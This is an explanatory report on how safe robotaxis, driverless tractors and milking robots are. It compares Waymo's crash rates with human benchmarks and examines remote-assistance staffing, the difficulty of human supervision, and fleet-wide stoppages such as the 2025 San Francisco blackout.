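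Raw collision counts can't replace this work because they include bumps that few people would call the police about. California's utilities commission counts any contact, however minor, and Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. That is about nine times its injury rate. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported to federal regulators, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

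### Could the result be luck?

Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same miles, and Waymo had about three. If Waymo's true rate matched the human rate, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes would be less than one in a hundred billion billion.

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. A fleet that averages nearly nine over this distance could have had only three by luck. Even at that rate, the reduction would be about 85%, and the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for there to be no reduction.

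The count of three may also be incomplete, because Waymo includes a crash only after obtaining a police report that records a death or an incapacitating injury. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The published rate for Phoenix corresponds to one serious crash, probably a fatal one from 2025, so the Scottsdale crash is probably not counted. Adding it would raise the total to four and cut the reduction to 93%.

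### What outside researchers found

Waymo's employees have done much of the research on its safety. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from the company, covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. Waymo (2026) reported that the reduction had grown to 92% by 170 million miles.

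Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a June post by Waymo (2026) that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different measure, liability claims, which depend more on who was at fault. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The injury figure is based on two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26.

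The most useful independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports on automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of 736 crashes to the police. Of these 159, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

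The researchers still depended on the companies' own descriptions, which may be flattering. Jang had an AI model read the same kind of descriptions. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified this in only seven.

Police involvement is a rough check on the IIHS judgments. Based on the percentages Teoh and colleagues give, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, compared with the 159 that IIHS judged reportable. If Waymo's driverless crashes follow the same pattern, counting those that involved police instead would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%.

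### Is it a fair comparison?

The choice of area makes a large difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer reportable crashes and 76% fewer injury crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's benchmark for them is 6.71.

Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's method is the better match in principle, but both methods are reasonable and their benchmarks differ by a factor of five, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Waymo's cars still seem safer than human drivers, since even Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 47% below the lower IIHS benchmark.

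Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven cars' crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a modest part of the overall result.

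The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A regulator might reasonably want robotaxis to match a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The second Swiss Re study used a somewhat tougher standard than the average by comparing Waymo only with drivers of recent car models. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

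An average also doesn't show whether a car behaved well in a particular case. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo's comparison assumes a human who started at the same speed, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly than 17 mph.

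Crash statistics omit some harms. They do not count a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it, as The Verge Today (2026) points out, or one that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymos have also killed animals, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* describes the protests that followed in San Francisco.

Insurers are not yet ready to charge different premiums for automated driving. Their trade association NAMIC wants better data on how often crashes happen, what causes them and how much repairs cost (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). Repair costs matter because a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor, so a car that crashes less often isn't necessarily cheaper to insure.

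### What about deaths?

Deaths are so rare per mile that automated cars would have to drive a very long way to prove they are safer than people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far they would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse.

Suppose the cars cause deaths at the human rate, *R* per mile. Over *n* miles, the average number of deaths is *Rn*, and the probability of having none is e^(−*Rn*). To be 95% confident that the cars' rate is no higher than *R*, this probability must be 5% or less:

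e^(−*Rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) ÷ *R* ≈ 3.0 ÷ *R*

The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives RAND's figure of *n* ≈ 275 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million automated miles, according to Fortune (2016). At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that figure and would have passed it in about a week.

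But the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in at least three crashes involving a Waymo:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla traveling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died. Humanoid Liability reports that police arrested the Tesla's driver.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Boing Boing (2025) covered the crash.
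- **Dallas, August 2026.** A car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's figures end in June and do not cover Dallas.

According to these accounts, a human driver or rider set off each crash. But the benchmark includes crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo's count must too. With two deaths by June instead of none, RAND's method would require about 578 million miles.

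That test is too harsh on Waymo, though. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars. Waymo's rate includes any death in a crash involving one of its cars, but divides only by Waymo's own miles. A fairer comparison uses the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in such crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, in four of Waymo's metropolitan areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo was in two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

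Deaths may not fall as much as serious crashes. The third serious crash in Waymo's count is probably one from November 2023, described in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. The fleeing car ran the light in San Francisco and hit a Waymo and another car, then two pedestrians. If this was the third crash, two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, compared with about one in ten for human drivers. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern. But a cautious robotaxi can avoid most of the crashes it might cause and still be hit by someone driving at 95 mph, and crashes at that speed are especially deadly.

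### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate crash rates. Companies must report crashes, but not miles driven, to federal regulators, so outsiders can't tell how often the other fleets crash, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains.

Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles with no human driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. Even a record of no injury crashes would prove very little, because an average human driver would have about a 29% chance of matching it. Tesla also had the descriptions of its crashes withheld from the public federal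 data through 2025, which made it hard to judge individual crashes.

Tesla publishes more about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance package. In late 2025 it reported about five million miles per major collision with the system on, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. But Tesla's customers drive newer cars than average, and the five-million-mile figure includes trips on which the driver corrected the system.

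Baidu said in late 2025 that its robotaxis covered about 10 million kilometers, or 6.3 million miles, for each airbag deployment. Waymo reports roughly 20 million miles for each deployment in its own cars. The two companies drive in different traffic and may count deployments differently, so these figures don't show that Waymo is three times as safe. Baidu has not published a list of crashes or a matched human benchmark that would let outsiders check its claim, and Pony.ai and WeRide haven't either.

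Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's cars met the same SAE definition of Level 4 as Waymo's.

### Tractors without drivers

Farming is far more dangerous than most work. In the United States in 2023, agriculture, forestry and fishing had about 20 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 for all workers. A common cause of death among farmers is a tractor overturning on a slope or at the edge of a ditch. Older federal estimates put such deaths at roughly 100 a year.

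Taking the driver out of a tractor prevents driver deaths in overturns, but a roll bar and a seat belt also prevent nearly all such deaths on a tractor that has them. In the early 2010s, about four in ten American farm tractors still had no roll bar, mostly because they were old. Farmers usually put driverless kits on newer tractors that already have this protection, so the kits save fewer lives than they would on older tractors without it.

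People on the ground are still at risk. Tractors run over bystanders and farmers who have climbed down, and spinning shafts catch clothing. Cameras on every side of a tractor might detect a child whom a tired operator would miss. But dust or tall crops can hide a person from a camera, and whoever refills the planter must be certain that the tractor won't start moving.

The United States has no national count of injuries from driverless tractors, because the federal crash-reporting order covers only public roads. We could not learn much from a count yet, because so few of the machines are operating. The country has about four million tractors, so 100 overturn deaths a year is one for every 40,000 machines. At that rate, 300 driverless tractors, about as many as Sabanto has in use, would have one fatal overturn every 133 years on average. We would therefore expect years without a death even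 if driverless tractors were no safer than ordinary ones.

### Cow health under milking robots

Milking robots have been in use long enough for veterinary researchers to study thousands of cows. The main concern is mastitis, a painful udder infection that raises the number of immune cells in the milk. In many European herds that switched to robots in the 1990s and 2000s, researchers found that these cell counts rose, especially in the first year. Some herds later recovered, and well-managed robot herds can match conventional ones.

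Milking robots can contribute to udder infections in several ways. A robot may run its normal cleaning cycle and attach the cup to a teat that is still dirty, which a person could see and wipe again. One machine also milks dozens of cows, so it can spread bacteria if it doesn't clean the cups properly between them. And when a robot fails to attach a cup, milk stays in that part of the udder for hours longer. But farmers often build a new barn and change the feed when they install robots, so the studies can't easily separate the effects of the robots from those of the other changes.

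Detecting illness is hard because most milkings are healthy, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 60 cows each visit a milking robot 2.5 times a day, and its sensors correctly clear 99% of healthy milkings. With 150 milkings a day, the farmer gets about 1.5 false alarms daily, or nearly 550 a year. A herd that size might have 15 or 20 real cases of visible mastitis a year. To avoid missing sick cows, the farmer has to keep checking the alarms and spend a lot of time on healthy ones.

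A lame cow walks to the robot less often, so she goes too long between milkings unless someone fetches her. In a conventional barn, a worker brings the whole herd in and can see which cows are limping. Farmers with robots can detect lameness from the visit records, sometimes earlier, but only if they read them.

Milking robots also have some advantages for the cows. Cows can be milked more often when they are producing the most milk, which relieves pressure in the udder, and they don't have to wait in a crowded pen. Studies of heart rate and behavior have generally found that robotic milking is no more stressful than milking by people.

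## What do people still do once the machine is in charge?

Robotaxi companies have taken the driver out of the car, but they still employ people to give it remote guidance, retrieve it when it gets stuck and clean it. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. In a car with driver assistance, a person has to watch the road constantly, and experiments show that people do this badly. Farmers with milking robots and driverless tractors do less routine work but must be available when something goes wrong.

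### How a robotaxi gets help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026) compared its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's reply was the most detailed, and describes roughly this sequence:

1. The car's software meets something it can't interpret with confidence, such as a blocked lane. It keeps driving if it safely can, and otherwise slows down or stops.
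2. It sends images and a question to a pool of agents. The system picks a free agent who has the right training for that kind of question.
3. The software keeps working on the problem. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.
4. If the car is still unsure, the agent answers the question or suggests a path, usually within seconds.
5. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors show at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The agent moves on to another car.

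Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car dirty. Others keep the car waiting until someone replies. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that a car at a traffic light with no power may wait for an agent to confirm that it can cross. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, these requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

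Waymo's agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake that the software hasn't noticed.

Remote agents can also make mistakes. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed, according to the federal crash investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

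The developers all told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. That is a good safeguard when an agent suggests a path and the sensors can see a cyclist in it, but a much weaker one when the agent supplies a fact that the software could not work out for itself. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly and moved off only after an agent gave it the wrong answer.

### Advice and remote driving

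The SAE definitions treat responding to a car's request for help as assistance rather than driving. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman accepts that remote agents don't steer cars through city streets, but argues that deciding whether a light is red, or whether a car may pass a school bus, is part of driving. The Austin case supports his view, whatever legal duties the agents turn out to have.

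Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advising a stationary car, where it is usually tolerable. A car at 30 mph travels 11 feet in a quarter of a second, so a remote driver would always be steering from a slightly old picture. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no standard for how much delay is safe in remote assistance.

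The table combines the developers' letters with what they later told Markey's staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
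| Zoox | Several US centers | No | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

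Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. It disclosed them at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licenses. Senator Markey's office objects that they have not passed an American driving test. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and keeps the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, in the United States.

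The agent involved in the school bus error was in Michigan and the car was standing still, so a missing US license or a slow connection is unlikely to have contributed, although Markey's office also suggests that either may have.

### How often cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, so California's filings are unusually useful, though incomplete. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 161,824 assistance stops in the third quarter, or about 4 per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the second quarter.

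The count probably uses the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car has stopped and cannot proceed without outside help. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets a minimum of 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for reports on individual stops. With either minimum, the count leaves out the many requests that end sooner. It may also include some stops that would have ended without help, because Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

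Because the number of stops per mile stayed flat, the work grows with the distance driven, even if the number of passengers doesn't. Waymo gave slightly fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second but drove 18% more miles, so stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4. Empty cars can also get stuck and need the same help.

If Waymo reaches its planned 20,000 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year, its cars would make 4.9 million stops a year at the current rate, or more than 13,000 a day. Waymo told Markey that better software had substantially reduced requests per mile over time and that it expected the decline to continue. The California figures show no improvement between spring and summer 2026, though two quarters are too short to test Waymo's claim, especially while the company is expanding into new areas.

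### How many cars can one person support?

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent. The cars drove four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent worked. At California's later rate, each agent would have handled fewer than two of the counted stops an hour, plus an unknown number of shorter requests.

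Goldman Sachs gives a much lower ratio for the industry, at six vehicles per remote worker, and expects it to reach 26 by 2035, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Part of the difference may be that Goldman Sachs counts all employees instead of only those on duty. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours a week, so Waymo's 70 desks would need about 300 people, or one for every ten cars.

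A large fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff than a small one, as long as cars need help at unrelated times. If 16 agents are busy on average, the number busy at any moment typically varies by about √16, or 4, so the company needs about 23 agents to have enough 95% of the time, which is 44% more than the average. If 1,600 are busy on average, the number typically varies by only 40, so 1,666 agents are enough, which is 4% more than the average.

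This saving disappears when one event leaves many cars needing help at once. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models the problem for remote robotaxi staff. If 500 cars stop at the same time, a team sized for ordinary days can't answer all 500 people waiting. Zoox told Markey that it takes robotaxis out of service or brings in more staff when its agents get too busy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup teams, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

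### The rest of the staff

A taxi driver does much more than drive. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, George Washington University researchers Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) found that companies spread some of the other tasks across several jobs, combine others into a single job, and create new jobs to support the machine.

People still deal with crashes. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. A human driver would have done both. If a car can't move even with remote help, a field crew has to drive or tow it away.

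People also clean the cars. A taxi driver notices when a passenger is sick on the back seat, but a robotaxi may have to return to a depot for cleaning. A Waymo depot worker told Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, that the job involves cleaning up a lot of feces. Waymo also relies on mechanics, electricians and security guards, and on drivers who test the cars in new cities and gather data for the maps.

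As the driving improves, remote staff spend more time dealing with passengers. Agents at Pony.ai told KrASIA that cars once stopped behind parked vehicles and waited for guidance but now usually drive around them. One agent now spends much of the day asking people to fasten seat belts or close doors. New recruits get about a month of training and then typically work under an experienced colleague for six months.

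These jobs don't replace all the driving jobs. An earlier study from the same university modelled a switch from taxis to robotaxis and found 57% to 76% fewer frontline jobs (cited in Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). The result depends heavily on how many cars each worker can support.

Some machines that look independent each need a human attendant, so they save little labor. Researchers who studied sidewalk delivery robots found that staff drove them manually to their waiting places in the morning and followed them along their routes, sometimes hiding in nearby buildings so that customers wouldn't see them. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) calls this "staged autonomy".

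### Bainbridge's argument

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work left to people can be harder than the work they had before. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators had begun to supervise machines they had previously controlled by hand.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and operators get little practice when the machine works well. The failure is also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before automation.

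The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either running the plant by hand for a while or using a simulator. She also warned that early automation relied on the skills of operators who had learned to do the job manually, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Remote assistance partly avoids this problem because the car calls the agent and is supposed to stop safely if nobody answers. Agents also get steady practice because they serve many cars. But the easy cases disappear first. Motional told Markey that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These are shares, so they don't show that the total fell, but the mix of work has clearly changed.

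A driver supervising a Level 2 car faces all the problems Bainbridge described, and may have only a second or two to notice a mistake and correct it.

### What happens when people supervise a car

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth measured how hard it is to keep watch, because radar operators had been missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

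Driving experiments have since measured how long people take to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. When the car asked them to take over, with no emergency, they took from 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. At that speed, a car travels more than 600 feet in 6.1 seconds and half a mile in 26.

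In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers who had five seconds' warning to take over from an automated car before an obstacle decided what to do sooner than those who had seven, but generally responded less well. A review of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone, and less time if they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment.

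Victor and colleagues (2018) found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* that the remedy those results suggest, making drivers keep their eyes on the road, is not enough. They had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the car failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its path. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of the 76 hit the object while looking straight at it. These drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

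Studies on test tracks and in simulators are limited because nobody expects to get hurt. Field studies avoid this problem but are usually small. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those whose car could steer itself were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention with the system on as when driving manually. They had shown little difference at the start, so the inattention seems to have come with familiarity.

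### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier path, so it didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car. It recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted braking system whenever the software was driving.

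The design therefore depended on the employee, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the impact. According to records, a television program was streaming on the employee's phone. The employee looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel too late.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber, which had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked whether employees were paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

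Employing someone to watch evidently doesn't guarantee that they will. This employee was trained and on camera, and had driven the route many times without trouble. Ordinary car owners don't have that training, and they have at least as much opportunity to get used to a system that nearly always works.

### Tesla's drivers

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the largest investigation of how owners supervise their cars. It had examined 956 reported crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was or might have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The investigators had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds.

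NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for how much the system let drivers do. At the time, the car mainly checked for small movements of the steering wheel, which a person can make while looking elsewhere. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the change was enough, because crashes had continued.

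When supervision failed in the crashes the investigators looked at, the driver often had several seconds in which to act. The figures leave out drivers who noticed a problem and braked in time, so we can't use them to estimate how often supervision fails overall.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covering about 2.9 million cars. The investigation began with 58 reports of the system breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Some drivers said the car gave them no warning. A driver approaching a red light has to judge whether the car is braking late or not braking at all, and by the time that is clear it may be too late to stop.

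### On call at the farm

A milking robot doesn't need anyone to watch it, but the farmer can get a call about a serious fault at any hour. A robot with 60 cows is busy for about 17.5 hours a day. If it stops at midnight and nobody notices until four, 25 milkings are overdue, which is nearly three hours of extra work. With only 27% of its time free, the robot needs about 11 hours to catch up. To avoid that backlog, the farmer has to get up and deal with the fault during the night.

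Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016) surveyed 228 Finnish dairy farmers who used these robots. The farmers generally reported less physical strain than before, but night alarms, constant standby and difficulty finding relief workers who understood the machine caused stress. A farm with one operator has nobody to take the next shift. By comparison, May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Aurora's shifts end after 12 hours.

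Supervising a driverless tractor leaves longer gaps between tasks. Planting faults are the hardest to catch, because the tractor can keep driving while the seed goes in wrong. If a fault began just after a check, the sensors missed it, and the next check came four hours later, Quint Pottinger's tractor in Kentucky would have planted about 18 acres badly. The supervisor therefore has to be able to tell from the readings whether the tractor is planting well, and be close enough to go and fix any fault.

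There is little direct evidence that farmers are losing skills. Most people who supervise these machines today learned the work by hand, as did the operators Bainbridge described in early automated plants. Someone who starts on a farm with automatic steering may never learn to plant a straight row by eye, and a new dairy worker may handle far fewer udders than their parents did.

Airline pilots offer some guidance because they have used automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognizing instrument failures. If farming is similar, people will still be able to steer a tractor when the guidance fails,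 but may be slower to notice a faulty planter or a sick cow.

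## What happens when many machines fail at once?

Robotaxis that rarely crash can still stop in large numbers at once. This happened three times in San Francisco between December 2025 and November 2026, and once in Wuhan, China. The cars depended on the same software, remote staff and phone networks, so one event could affect many of them. In May 2024, a solar storm disrupted tractor guidance across the American Midwest during planting. However, most tractors had an operator in the cab, and the work could usually wait a day or two.

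### Why a safe fleet can still stop together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables many machines because they share software, power, signals or support staff.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars is stuck for one hour in every 100. If the cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, about ten are stuck at any moment, and hardly ever more than 25. If they all get stuck for the same reason, the whole fleet runs normally for 99 hours and then stops for one. Each car loses the same amount of time either way, so an average per car or per mile doesn't show whether the stoppages are a minor nuisance or block a whole city.

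Crash rates are even less informative about this risk, because they leave out cars that only block the road.

Cars running the same software are likely to have trouble at the same junctions, and then they all need help from the same staff. When a traffic light goes dark, some human drivers wait, some edge forward and some turn around. Human drivers can still fail together, for example on an icy road.

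### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote agent to confirm before it crosses.

The timeline below combines the account Waymo gave the state utilities commission in January 2026 with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

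| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and agents fall behind |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks its way and delays it by 40 minutes |
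| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of blocked streets than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times.

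Waymo points out that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals. The city's records give a better idea of the disruption, although staff were too busy to record everything. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one lasting 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone in total, mostly on hold.

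The blackout itself caused much of the extra work that day. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars.

It is less clear why the cars coped for five hours before running into trouble. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. A spokesperson had earlier also cited the outage's effect on local connectivity, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*. The sun set just before 5 pm that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to interpret, though Waymo has not given that as a reason.

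In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility, that the system for sorting requests was poor. He notes that this can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. If five are stuck in a line, an agent who helps the fifth achieves nothing until someone has moved the first.

### How many staff would a surge need?

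Waymo doesn't publish how long an agent spends on each request, so this calculation assumes two minutes. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars made 161,824 assistance stops in California over 92 days:

161,824 ÷ (92 × 24 hours) ≈ 73 stops an hour

73 × 2 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 2.4 agents busy on average

Now suppose a blackout makes 1,000 cars ask for help once each within ten minutes:

1,000 × 2 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 200 agents

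The 70 or so agents Waymo has on duty would need about 29 minutes to answer every request, even if they ignored every other city. If each request took 30 seconds, 50 agents would be enough. Waymo could therefore settle much of the argument about staffing by publishing how long requests take to handle.

The cars may need help again at the next dark signal. Suppose 500 cars each drive for three minutes between dark signals and ask for help at every one. Seventy agents can answer 35 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer only about every 14 minutes and spends more than nine of those minutes waiting in the road.

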